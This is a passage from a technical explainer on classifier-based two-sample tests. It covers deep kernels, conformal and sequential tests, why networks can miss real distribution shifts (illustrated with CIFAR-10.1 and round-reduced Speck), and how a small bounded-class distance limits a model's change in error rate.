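The ideal logit for an item x is log(Q(x)/P(x)), and its true average is higher on Q than on P whenever the two distributions differ. A trained network doesn't need to match this ideal closely, because with enough held-out draws a test can detect even a slightly higher average logit on Q. Cheng and Cloninger prove that a large enough network can detect differences this way when the probabilities of extreme values fall off quickly. The network can be much smaller if the data have many measurements but vary in only a few ways.

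They also list three reasons why a trained network's logit falls short of the ideal: the network may be too small, there may be too few training draws, or the optimiser may find a poor solution. We can't tell from a statistic near zero whether any of these is the cause.

The logit test is often better than the accuracy test, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues compared the two on simulated particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons. At a sample size of 3,000, the logit test detected the difference in 40% of runs and the accuracy test in 26%. At 5,000, the logit test detected it in 45% of runs and the accuracy test in 59%.

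### Learning what to compare

Both of those tests judge each held-out draw separately. Kernel tests compare the held-out draws with each other. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two items are, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses it to compare two distributions:

MMD² = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

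This quantity is zero if P = Q and, for kernels called characteristic, positive whenever P and Q differ. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which makes similarity fall smoothly with distance. But for photographs, the distance between pixel values is only weakly related to what the pictures show, so the test may need an enormous number of draws.

Liu and colleagues use a neural network to learn the kernel. The network turns each item into a list of features, and a Gaussian kernel compares them. They train the network to maximise MMD² divided by its standard deviation, because this ratio largely determines the test's power when samples are large. They then compute the MMD on held-out draws and set the cutoff by shuffling labels.

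The full kernel also includes a small component that compares the raw items directly, which keeps it characteristic even if training goes badly. The test will therefore detect any fixed difference given enough held-out draws, although the number needed may be far more than anyone has. Liu and colleagues prove that the quantity they maximise on the training draws converges to its true value, so training finds a nearly optimal kernel if there is enough data and the optimisation succeeds.

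The accuracy test and the logit test are special cases of this method with very simple kernels. For the logit test, the kernel is the product of the two items' logits. Both tests use the held-out draws only to evaluate a rule that is already fixed, whereas a deep kernel fixes only the features, and the held-out draws then help determine where the two distributions differ.

The table shows how often each test found a real difference at the 5% level:

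| Problem | Accuracy | Average logit | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with different shapes | 83.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Ten-dimensional data with one changed correlation | 47.2% | 58.5% | 65.9% |
| Higgs boson collisions | 25.7% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 64.6% | 70.6% | 99.6% |

The largest gain came on the digits, with 400 real and 400 generated images. The accuracy test alone would have missed the difference there about one time in three. Much of the improvement comes from the training objective. When Liu and colleagues used the same kind of kernel but trained the network as an ordinary classifier, the average detection rate over the four problems fell from 76% to 60%, below the logit test's 66%.

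### Getting a good test from a weak classifier

A classifier may rank items well but put its cutoff in the wrong place. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.5. The best cutoff is 0.25, which gives an accuracy of 59.9%, and the accuracy test needs about 160 held-out draws for 80% power. If training puts the cutoff at 2.25, the classifier still ranks the items in the same order, but its accuracy falls to 51.4% and the test needs about 8,000 draws.

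*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) builds a test that uses only how the classifier's scores rank. The analyst takes one held-out draw from Q and a set of fresh draws from P, scores them all with the classifier, and records the rank of the draw from Q. If P = Q, that draw is equally likely to have any rank. The analyst repeats this for many draws from Q, with new draws from P each time, and checks whether the ranks are spread evenly. The false alarm rate is correct for any classifier and sample size, provided the scoring rule is fixed before the test.

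The power depends on the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier scores a random draw from P as more P-like than a random draw from Q. Random scores give an AUC of ½. In the example above, the AUC is about 64% for either cutoff. The best possible scores give an AUC of at least ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

Bansal and colleagues also prove that if the typical error in the estimated ratio P(x)/Q(x) is ε, this error moves the average rank toward its no-difference value by at most an amount proportional to ε^(2/3). A moderately inaccurate classifier can therefore still give a useful test.

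Drawing a new set from P for every draw from Q can require a lot of data. A second version reuses a single set, so it needs no more data than the ordinary accuracy test, but its false alarm rate is only approximately correct, and only for large samples. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a model that reconstructs images of galaxies distorted by gravity, gradually adding a known bias to the model's output. At 60% of the full bias, the accuracy test found the difference in 28% of runs and the ranking test in 50%. They then kept the full bias and damaged the classifier by blending its weights with random ones. With 80% random weights, the accuracy test found the difference in 40% of runs and the ranking test in 74%. Each figure comes from only 50 runs, but the ranking test also did better in their other experiments.

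The classifier's ranking of samples must still contain some information about which distribution they came from. When Bansal and colleagues rotated a classifier's boundary until its scores had the same distribution under P and Q, the test reported a difference 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. The test would do no better using a network that has learned nothing about a hidden parity.

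### Tests that can run until the evidence is clear

A test with a fixed m can end just short of a clear result, and an analyst who then collects more data and tests again raises the false alarm rate. Sequential tests let the analyst check after every draw. They are often described as a series of bets against the claim that there is no difference. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore report a difference as soon as the bettor reaches 20 units.

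Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, use a previously trained classifier to tell which distribution a new stream of draws comes from. When the only candidates are P and Q, the test bets that the next label will be "Q" whenever "Q" has been the more common label so far. These bets lose money on average if the stream comes from P and the classifier labels most draws from P correctly. The money grows if the stream comes from Q and the classifier also labels most draws from Q correctly.

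Let Δ be the probability that the classifier labels a draw from Q "Q" minus the probability that it labels it "P". The expected number of draws before the test stops is at most of order:

log(1/(αΔ)) / Δ²

where α is the false alarm rate. Halving Δ therefore roughly quadruples the length of the test.

The size of the training set has a separate effect. Hsu and Shekhar prove that any test of this kind that also works with the roles of P and Q swapped needs at least log(1/α)/J training draws from each distribution. Here J is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. For the earlier animal pictures J is about 0.24, so at α = 5% the minimum is 13 training draws from each. (This is only a minimum, and training a real network would take many more.)

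More training data shortens the test only up to a point. Hsu and Shekhar give a lower bound on the worst-case probability that the test is still running after a given number of draws. This bound falls as the training set grows, but it stays above zero even with unlimited training data. A longer test can't make up for bad training, because if the classifier labels most draws from Q as "P", bets on "Q" will usually lose even when the stream comes from Q.

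Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, combines training and testing. The draws arrive in pairs, x from P and y from Q. The network first scores the pair, and only then may train on it, so every draw serves both purposes without a fixed split. If η(x) is the network's probability that x came from P, the bettor's money is multiplied by:

4 · η(x) · (1 − η(y))

For the animal pictures, the correct probabilities are 0.625 for a cat, 0.5 for a dog and 0.333 for a bird. A pair with a cat from P and a bird from Q multiplies the money by 1.67, and a pair with a bird from P and a cat from Q halves it. The logarithm of the money grows by about 0.059 per pair on average, so it takes roughly 50 pairs to reach 20 units.

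No valid test can make the logarithm of the money grow faster in the long run than the correct probabilities do. Ramdas shows that an imperfect network's growth rate is lower by exactly its excess log loss, where log loss is the usual measure of error when training a classifier. If a network always outputs 0.5, the money stays at 1. An overconfident network can lose money even when P and Q differ. So a bettor who has made no money after a million pairs may have had a bad network, and so may an analyst with a score near 50%.

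### How long the network trained

A network can also miss a difference because training stopped too early. *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis* (Khurana, Cheng and Cloninger, 2024) studies networks that output zero for every item before training. The test statistic is the difference between the network's average outputs on P and on Q.

Early in training, a network's output behaves approximately like a sum of fixed patterns, each of which it learns at its own speed. Suppose the difference between P and Q lies along a single pattern with speed λ, and let c be the value that the statistic would eventually reach. After training time t, the statistic is:

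c · (1 − e^(−λt))

The statistic reaches a detection level ε, which must be below c, at time (1/λ) · ln(c/(c − ε)). Reaching half of c takes 0.69/λ, so a pattern that the network learns 100 times more slowly takes 100 times as long to detect. (The paper's printed detection time multiplies by λ, but its formula for the statistic implies dividing by λ, as here.) Networks often learn broad, smooth differences quickly and fine-grained ones slowly. The hidden parity is an extreme case, learned so slowly that no realistic amount of training would be enough to detect it.

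Training for longer doesn't always help, because the network also starts to fit chance patterns in its training draws. Khurana and colleagues prove that if the difference between P and Q is strong enough and lies along the fast patterns, the network will very probably reach a given detection level sooner than it would if P and Q were identical. The proof covers only short training, since the approximation gets worse over time. Shuffling the labels of held-out draws keeps the false alarm rate at 5% however long the network trains, so overtraining reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid.

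Khurana's *Neural Network Two-Sample Testing* describes an experiment with two 20-dimensional distributions that differ only in how their first two coordinates are correlated. A two-layer network was trained on 6,000 draws from each distribution, with another 1,000 from each held out. As training went on, the test reported a difference much more often than in a control experiment with identical distributions.

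### Reporting a null result

"The classifier could not distinguish the datasets" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge the result. A more useful report might read:

We took a convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fully retrained it on n = 50,000 images from each source. It labelled m = 20,000 held-out images with 50.2% accuracy (95% interval 49.5% to 50.9%). The test had 80% power to detect an accuracy of 50.9%, an advantage of 0.018. When we blurred 5% of the images in one of two samples from the same source, the same pipeline detected the difference in 18 of 20 runs.

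The architecture and n help readers judge which differences the network could have learned. The report should also include the training time, the stopping rule, and the number of other networks the analysts tried.

A pretrained network may discard the information that separates P from Q. For example, a network trained to recognise objects may discard faint sensor noise, which could be the only difference between two cameras. If the analysts freeze such a network and train only a final layer on its features, no amount of data will recover that information. Ramdas notes that retraining the earlier layers can recover it.

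The smallest detectable advantage, here 0.018, depends only on m. The test would detect a rule with that advantage if the network had learned one, but the figure doesn't show whether 50,000 training images were enough to learn it. Planting a difference between the two sets of images and checking whether the classifier finds it tests the whole pipeline, including the training.

The analyst can plant a difference of known size by taking two samples from the same source and altering a small share of one. If the share is 5%, the total variation distance is at most 0.05, and no classifier can have an accuracy above 52.5%. This check is much harder than the one used by Rafi and colleagues, who blurred every image. The analyst then trains a new network on the altered data and repeats the process with smaller and smaller shares until the pipeline starts to miss the difference. Runs with nothing altered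 show the false alarm rate.

The planted difference should resemble the one the analyst is worried about. A pipeline that detects blur added to 5% of images may still miss a changed correlation between two background objects, even if the change affects every image.

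## When have networks missed a difference that was there?

A well-documented case involves CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train image classifiers on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. By 2018 they had been tuning models against the same 10,000 pictures for almost ten years, so the scores might no longer have shown how well the models handled new pictures. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a second test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Every classifier they tested did worse on it, by 3 to 15 percentage points. But when they trained neural networks to tell the new pictures from the old ones, the networks barely beat guessing.

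### Building a second test set

CIFAR-10's pictures came from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million thumbnails collected by searching the internet for about 75,000 nouns. Many suitable pictures remained unused, so Recht and colleagues could choose a new test set from the same pool. They worked out which nouns the original pictures belonged to and matched the proportions. One of them took the role of the original student labellers and looked through the old pictures for each noun before picking new ones. Another reviewed the choices, as the original researchers had done. Nobody ran a classifier on the new pictures until the set was finished. The new set, called CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 pictures.

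Let P be the distribution of the old test pictures and Q the distribution of the new ones. Despite a very careful attempt to make P and Q the same by hand, the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network, fell from 93.6% on the old pictures to 85.3% on the new ones. Even the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. With 2,000 pictures, chance changes a score by only about a point. Retuning VGG-16's training settings recovered half a point at most. People didn't seem to find the new pictures harder. When nine graduate students labelled the pictures that the most models had misclassified, they did slightly better on the new ones.

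To see whether a network could detect the difference, Recht and colleagues trained two sizes of ResNet, another standard design, on 1,600 old and 1,600 new pictures, then tested them on 400 more of each. Starting from random weights, the networks scored 50.1% and 50.3%. Starting from weights already trained to classify CIFAR-10, they scored 52.9% and 53.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the best score is 49.6% to 56.6%, which includes 50%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the networks "could not discriminate well" between the two sets.

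Recht, Roelofs and colleagues also added about 1,000 of the new pictures to the usual 50,000 training pictures, retrained VGG-16, and tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so. If Q were very different from P, training on some pictures from Q should have helped. Accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% in two runs, compared with 84.9% without the extra pictures. When they first reported this experiment in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they took the result as further evidence that there were no large shifts between the two distributions. In 2019 they added another possible explanation, that the model can't learn the new distribution.

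The retraining experiment is weak evidence either way. The extra pictures made up only 2% of the training data, and a score on 1,000 pictures has a margin of error of about two points. The new set may also contain more hard pictures, which a thousand extra training examples wouldn't necessarily make easy to classify.

Recht and colleagues argued in 2018 that the pattern of scores rules out P = Q, and they blamed the accuracy drop on small differences in how people chose the pictures. To support this explanation, they built three new test sets for ImageNet, a much larger collection, using one pool of candidate pictures. All three sets contained only correctly labelled pictures, but they differed in how consistently paid workers had agreed that a picture showed its class. This difference alone changed the models' average accuracy by about 14 points.

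### A model's mistakes as a distinguisher

Recht and colleagues already had a better way to tell new pictures from old ones than any of their four ResNets. It was to label a picture "new" if VGG-16 misclassified it and "old" otherwise.

This rule outputs "new" for 14.7% of the new pictures and 6.4% of the old ones, so its advantage is 0.083. With equal numbers of old and new pictures, its accuracy is about 54.2%. That is higher than the best ResNet's score but within that score's confidence interval. The ResNet experiment was therefore too small to rule out an advantage as large as the one this rule gets from VGG-16's mistakes.

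How convincing the rule looks depends on the test. The table uses the numbers of mistakes to expect at VGG-16's measured error rates.

| Test | Expected result | Standard deviations from no difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 800 pictures | 433 correct | 2.3 | About 1% |
| Error rates on 400 new and 400 old pictures | 59 mistakes against 26 | 3.8 | About 1 in 10,000 |
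| Error rates on the full test sets | 294 in 2,000 against 640 in 10,000 | 12.6 | Less than 1 in 10^30 |

On 800 pictures, the confidence interval for the rule's accuracy would run from 50.6% to 57.6%, which only just excludes 50%. Comparing the error rates on the two sets gives much stronger evidence from the same pictures. The rule outputs "new" for only about one picture in ten, so if the two sets had the same error rate, its number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about 9, compared with about 14 for 800 coin tosses. The lopsided classifier for the two random piles benefited from the same effect.

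The full test sets give the strongest result, and an analyst can use all of them because the rule needs no training on new pictures. VGG-16 was trained on the 50,000 original training pictures and no samples from Q, whereas the ResNets needed 80% of the scarce new pictures for training.

A less accurate model can make a better distinguisher:

| Model | Accuracy on old pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Advantage of its mistakes | Accuracy as a distinguisher |
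|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network in the 2019 study | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.029 | 51.5% |
| VGG-16 | 93.6% | 85.3% | 0.083 | 54.2% |
| Random filters, no deep network | 83.3% | 67.9% | 0.154 | 57.7% |

The model in the last row comes from the 2018 study. It passes each picture through 32,000 random filters, and only the simple classifier on top is trained. Using its mistakes to tell the two sets apart gives 57.7% accuracy, which is above the upper end of the confidence interval for the best ResNet.

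These calculations assume that the models score the same on the old test pictures as they would on fresh draws from P. That may not hold, because researchers spent years tuning models on those pictures. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the deep kernel test described earlier, state the same assumption when they discuss the accuracy drop. Recht and colleagues have good evidence for it. They divided the original training pictures into five parts, then repeatedly trained on four parts plus the old test set and tested on the part left out. A slightly different VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, about the same as on the old test set. On the new set it scored 84.9%. If years of tuning had inflated scores on the 10,000 old test pictures, the network should have scored lower on the left-out parts.

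The rule also needs each picture's correct label to determine whether VGG-16 made a mistake. It therefore proves that picture-label pairs have different distributions in the two sets, but not that the pictures do. If the new labellers had made more errors, VGG-16 would appear to make more mistakes even on the same kind of pictures. Recht and colleagues checked for this by looking at the new pictures that most models got wrong, and found them valid and recognisable.

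### A rule that needs no labels

In another check, they found that about 800 of the 10,000 old test pictures were near-duplicates of training pictures, with the same object in the same pose but perhaps a different zoom or colour. When they built the new set, they removed every picture with a near-duplicate anywhere in CIFAR-10. A distinguisher that uses only the pictures can therefore output "old" if a picture has a near-duplicate in the training set and "new" otherwise.

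The classifier outputs "old" for about 8% of the old pictures and none of the new ones, which gives an advantage of 0.08 and an accuracy of 54%. Among 400 old and 400 new pictures, we would expect it to find about 32 near-duplicates, all of them old. If the two sets were alike, the chance that all 32 would be old is less than one in four billion.

The rule needs the 50,000 training pictures as stored examples. Unlike the ResNets that started from random weights, the pretrained ones had already been trained on those pictures. This might be part of the reason they scored higher, though the difference could also be chance.

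The rule finds a real difference between the two sets, but the near-duplicates explain little of the accuracy drop. Models label almost all of the near-duplicates correctly, which inflates the old scores. Recht and colleagues calculated that removing them would lower a typical 93% score by only about 0.6 points. The actual drop for such models was more than 8 points.

### Later tests on the pictures

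Liu and colleagues tested whether the two sets of pictures differ, without using any labels. They trained each method on 1,000 pictures from each set and tested it on about 1,000 others from each. The table shows how often each method reported a difference at the 5% level, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Method | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Deep kernel | 74.4% |
| Average similarity to a few chosen points | 58.8% |
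| Average logit of a classifier | 52.9% |
| Accuracy of a classifier | 45.2% |
| Gaussian kernel with a tuned width | 31.6% |
| Averages at a few chosen frequencies | 17.1% |

All six rates are well above 5%, so there was a difference to detect, but the ordinary accuracy test missed it more than half the time.

That 45.2% detection rate is roughly what we would expect from a classifier with a true accuracy of 51.7%, tested on about 2,000 held-out pictures. On the 800 held-out pictures that Recht and colleagues used, a classifier with that accuracy would pass the accuracy test only about one time in four. This estimate is rough because the ten trained classifiers won't all have been equally good. The ResNets' failure is therefore unsurprising, even though the difference is real.

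Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, used the same two sets to try a test that doesn't train a neural network. An ordinary kernel test compares two samples by their average features, which the kernel defines. Theirs also compares how the features vary together. It summarises each sample as a Gaussian distribution over the features and measures the divergence between the two Gaussians.

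They do this because of a theorem they had proved earlier with a colleague. With a suitable kernel, if P and Q differ at all, their Gaussians don't overlap and the divergence between them is infinite. A finite sample can't yield an infinite divergence, so the test adds a stabilising term that keeps the result finite. The test sets its cutoff by shuffling labels. It tries 42 combinations of kernel width and stabilising term, and corrects for the number of combinations.

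| Pictures from each set | Detection rate | Detection rate of a standard kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21% | 7% |
| 500 | 29% | 11% |
| 750 | 61% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 29% |

When both samples came from the old set, the new test gave a false positive in 3% to 7% of runs. An analyst with 250 pictures from each set would usually have missed the difference, even with the better test.

The 82% detection rate comes from 75 repetitions that all drew on the same 2,000 or so new pictures, so any two samples of 1,000 shared about half their pictures. If the new set happened to be unusual, most of the repetitions would be affected. Even so, if P = Q, the detection rate averaged over all possible pairs of test sets would be about 5%, so at most about 6% of pairs could have a rate as high as 82%.

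Part of the difference may also come from the share of ships, which made up 8% of the pictures in the first version of the new set and 10% in the old one. Recht and colleagues balanced the classes before training their ResNets. Liu and colleagues used slightly more than 2,000 new pictures, so they probably didn't use the exactly balanced version, which has 2,000. In 1,000 pictures from each set, we would expect about 80 new ships and 100 old ones, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations. Even a test that only counted ships would miss that gap about half the time, so ships alone are unlikely to explain a detection rate of 74%.

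### What did the pretrained encoder know?

Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSciDACT*, separated the two sets with a method they designed to find unexpected signals in scientific data. An encoder, a neural network that summarises its input, turns each picture into four numbers. A kernel classifier then uses only those numbers to compare 1,500 new pictures with 8,500 old ones. To see what chance alone would produce, they repeated the comparison 500 times with old pictures in both groups.

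The least sensitive of the six kernel widths tested separated the sets by 2.2 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. The other five did better. With 500 repetitions, the method can't directly measure separations above about 2.9 standard deviations, so higher figures come from the tail of a theoretical curve fitted to the 500 results.

Most of the encoder was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Bright-Thonney and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only a small network at the end, using the labelled CIFAR-10 training pictures. This network was trained mainly to place pictures of the same class close together and pictures of different classes far apart. It never trained on the new pictures, and the comparison didn't use the test pictures' labels, so the result is evidence of a difference between the pictures themselves.

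But the encoder isn't neutral, because it learned what the ten classes look like from CIFAR-10's own training set. It probably places hard pictures between the clusters more often than easy ones. If so, it picks up much the same difference that shows in VGG-16's mistakes, without needing the labels. It had also trained on near-duplicates of about 8% of the old test pictures, and may place those pictures unusually close to the centre of a cluster. Repeating the test without them would show how much they contribute to the result.

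### Which cause applies?

A near-chance score on distributions that do differ can have several causes. To find the cause, an analyst can change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | What happens if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few held-out draws | Score the same network on more draws | The confidence interval shrinks until it excludes 50% |
| Too few training draws | Train the same kind of network on more data | The score rises |
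| A poor representation | Give the classifier different features of the same draws | The score rises without more data |
| Failed optimisation | Train the same network on the same kind of data in another way | The score rises without new features |

More than one cause can apply at once, and they affect each other. For example, a classifier with better features needs fewer training draws.

### Too few held-out draws

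With 800 held-out pictures, an accuracy test has 80% power only if the classifier's true accuracy is at least 54.4%. Of the rules above, only those that use the weaker models' mistakes reach that accuracy.

The best ResNet labelled about 425 of the 800 pictures correctly. In the one-sided test that Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe, 424 correct answers would be enough to report a difference at the 5% level. Recht and colleagues used a two-sided interval, which is stricter. They had also trained four networks, and after a standard correction for picking the best of four, the probability of such a score by chance is about 17%. They were right not to claim a difference, but the result was much too close to the threshold to suggest that there wasn't one.

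With cross-fitting, the same pictures would have yielded about 4,000 scores, 2,000 from each set. This would have lowered the accuracy needed for 80% power from 54.4% to about 52.0%, though dependence between the scores would change this figure a little.

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton made an early systematic study of how detection depends on the number of draws. They altered the test pictures of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by adding noise, removing pictures of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They gave each detection method between 10 and 10,000 of the test pictures. One method was an ordinary classifier two-sample test, which trained a ResNet on half the data.

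This method has a serious handicap when there are few pictures, because the network trains on only half of them, or 5 out of 10 test pictures. The accuracy test is also weak with small samples, even if training goes perfectly. Suppose noise affects 10% of the test pictures and a perfect classifier recognises every noisy one. With 100 pictures from each source, half of them held out, it would get about 55 of the 100 held-out pictures right. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires 61, so it would almost never pass. With 1,000 pictures from each source, it would get about 550 of the 1,000 held-out pictures right. The test then requires 532, so it would almost always pass.

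### Too few training draws

The ResNets trained on only 1,600 pictures from each set, and networks of that size can easily memorise 3,200 labels. It is hard to know whether more pictures would have helped, because only about 2,000 new ones exist.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He (2024) trained networks to tell which of three huge sets of web photographs a picture came from. All three sets were meant to cover the visual world broadly. With a million training pictures from each set, a network was right about 85% of the time on new pictures, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose with the number of training pictures, so a small experiment would have made the sets look more alike than they are.

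As a control, they also made three artificial datasets by sampling at random from a single collection and trained networks to tell them apart. The networks could memorise which training picture belonged to which dataset, but on new pictures they did no better than guessing. The high scores on the real datasets therefore reflect differences between the collections rather than a flaw in the procedure.

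In follow-up work, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) reduced the photographs to particular kinds of information, such as object outlines, and found that networks could still tell the collections apart, so the differences weren't limited to file formats or colour settings.

An analyst with plenty of data can check whether a classifier has missed something by training it on a quarter of the data, then half, then all. A score that is still rising at the end suggests that the classifier hasn't found everything yet. A score that stays near 50% is less informative. In the earlier example with 10,000 yes-or-no features, the score would stay flat until the classifier had enough data to pick out the useful feature.

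### A poor representation

The networks in a classifier two-sample test usually have to learn both how to describe a picture and which descriptions are more common in Q. A network that has already learned to describe pictures needs the new data only for the second task.

The method that did best for Rabanser and colleagues takes a classifier already trained on the ordinary task, such as recognising the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and runs it on pictures from both sources. For each picture, the classifier outputs a probability for each class. The method then compares the two sources one class at a time, using a standard test for single numbers, and corrects for having made ten comparisons.

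This method doesn't need to train on any of the test pictures, so it can use all of them for the comparison. The classifier was trained on 40,000 labelled pictures, while the ResNet in the ordinary two-sample test started with no training. Bright-Thonney and colleagues use a similar method, with four learned features instead of ten probabilities.

Like any pretrained network, the classifier may discard whatever changed. Rabanser and colleagues note that such a shift is trivial to construct, but guess that it is very rare unless somebody makes it on purpose. That guess seems reasonable for changes that make pictures harder to recognise, but less so for faint sensor noise or a changed background.

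There may be a representation problem in the CIFAR-10 case too. Both ResNets scored 2.8 points higher when they started from pretrained weights, but this is weak evidence because the margin of error on each score is about 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues' results are stronger evidence. With the same number of pictures, a tuned Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels detected the difference 32% of the time, while a deep kernel detected it 74% of the time.

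The choice of statistic also matters, even when no network learns any features. With 1,000 pictures from each set, Santoro and Panaretos's test found the difference 82% of the time, and the standard kernel test found it 29% of the time. An analyst who sees the weaker test fail can't tell whether the cause is the features, the way the test compares them, or the number of pictures.

### Failed optimisation

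In the remaining case, the network was large enough and had unlimited training data, but it learned nothing until its training method changed. Speck is a cipher that scrambles a block of data in a series of simple rounds, 22 in its smallest version. Aron Gohr (2019), in *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning*, studied weakened versions with fewer rounds. He encrypted pairs of messages that differed in one fixed way and trained a network to tell the resulting ciphertext pairs from the ciphertext pairs of unrelated messages.

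Each extra round makes the signal fainter. Gohr's networks were right about 93% of the time after five rounds, 79% after six and 62% after seven. After eight rounds, the same training method failed completely.

Gohr then trained the network in stages. The fixed difference between the two messages changes as the cipher runs, and after three rounds one difference is more likely than any other. He retrained his seven-round network on pairs that start with that difference and go through only five rounds. This resembles the last five rounds of the eight-round problem, but with a much clearer signal. Finally, he trained the network on the full eight rounds, and it reached 51.4% accuracy.

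The first failure is best explained by ordinary training not finding a useful rule, since staged training proved that the same kind of network could represent one. Training data wasn't limited, because a program can generate as many labelled pairs as needed. The test set was also large enough. Distinguishing an accuracy of 51.4% from chance with 80% power takes only about 8,000 held-out pairs, and Gohr tested on a million. The network received the whole ciphertexts, so no earlier step had discarded the signal.

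Gohr's problem was milder than the hidden parity, and a better starting point was enough to solve it.

A low training score can help to identify this kind of failure, because if a large network can't fit a modest set of training labels, something is wrong with the optimisation. But this test doesn't work when every batch contains fresh examples, as it can with a cipher. The network then has nothing to memorise, so its training score stays near 50% whether or not a signal exists. A more helpful approach is to start with an easier version of the problem, such as fewer rounds or a larger planted difference, and make it harder in steps, keeping the weights from one step to the next.

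Gohr also had a reason to keep trying when his first network scored no better than chance on the eight-round pairs. He knew there was a signal to find because a classical calculation, based on how likely each difference between two ciphertexts is, already separated the pairs with about 51.2% accuracy.

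## If no shift is detected, will a model's error rate stay the same?

People who look for a shift between P and Q often want to know only whether a model that works on P will also work on Q. Failing to detect a shift doesn't answer this question. In the CIFAR-10 case, VGG-16's error rate more than doubled on new pictures that the ResNets could barely tell from the old ones. A small enough bounded-class distance guarantees a stable error rate, but a near-chance score doesn't show that the distance is small.

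### Why a small distance limits the change in error

Any model's mistakes can serve as a distinguisher, as VGG-16's did: output "Q" when the model gets an item wrong and "P" otherwise. Call this rule the model's error indicator. Its advantage is:

error rate on Q − error rate on P

If the bounded-class distance between P and Q is at most e, no rule in the class has an advantage above e. So if the class contains the error indicator, the model's error rate can rise by at most e from P to Q. If the class also contains the opposite rule, which outputs "P" on the model's mistakes, the error rate can't fall by more than e either.

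This proof doesn't depend on how the model works. Suppose the best rule in the class has an accuracy of 51%, so e is 0.02. A model with a 5% error rate on P then has an error rate between 3% and 7% on Q. A model with a 0.1% error rate on P could have an error rate of up to 2.1% on Q, which is 21 times as high.

### When the guarantee doesn't apply

The class may not contain the error indicator. In a task with two possible labels, switching the model's label wherever the indicator marks a mistake would solve the task perfectly. For a hard task, there may be no network of the size the analyst trained that can identify every mistake.

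The search can also miss a shift because it has too little data. Suppose a model has a 0% error rate on P, the first of the two random piles described earlier, and a 100% error rate on Q, the second. A classifier trained to tell the piles apart using a few million draws from each would still have an accuracy very close to 50%.

Finally, the correct labels can change while the inputs stay the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions models that detect illegal images. If the law changes after training, some of the correct labels change too, but a test that compares only the images cannot detect this.

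In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) prove this by comparing two situations in which the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. In the first, the test labels follow the same rule as in training. In the second, every test label is reversed. A procedure that receives no test labels gets the same data in both situations, so it must behave the same way. If it approves a model with a 1% error rate in the first situation, it also approves that model in the second, where the error rate is 99%.

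An analyst with labelled draws from Q can skip the search, because the error indicator is then a single known rule. With 1,000 labelled draws, an estimated error rate near 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, whether the inputs, the labels, or both changed. But labels can be slow or expensive to get, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that privacy rules may forbid labelling users' messages.

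### Comparing the model with other rules

Without labels from Q, the analyst can't check the error indicator directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, get around this by comparing the model with other rules in the class H that it came from. For any two rules g and g′ in H, they ask how much more often the two disagree under one distribution than under the other. Their divergence is:

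2 × the largest value of |Pr_P(g ≠ g′) − Pr_Q(g ≠ g′)|

Half of this divergence, which we call D, is the bounded-class distance for rules of the form "output 'Q' if g and g′ disagree".

Now let h be the model, and let h* be the rule in H with the smallest total error, adding its error rates on P and Q. Call that total λ. We can limit the error of h on Q in three steps:

1. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree.
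2. The rate at which h and h* disagree on Q is at most D higher than the rate on P.
3. On P, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Putting these together gives:

error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + D + λ

The λ term accounts for changed labels. If every label is reversed, λ is 1 and the limit is useless. Measuring λ requires labels from Q, so an analyst without them has to argue that it is small. Ben-David and colleagues make this argument for product reviews, where one classifier could probably separate praise from complaints for any kind of product.

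Estimating D from N unlabelled draws from each distribution adds an allowance for sampling error:

4 × √((2d log(2N) + log(2/δ)) / N)

Here d is the VC dimension of H and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The review experiments used linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each kind of product. With these values the allowance is about 9, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 12 billion reviews for each kind of product. Ben-David and colleagues say they had far too little data for the limit to give meaningful numbers, so they use it only to predict which differences matter.

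### Why a bad domain classifier gives a good-looking limit

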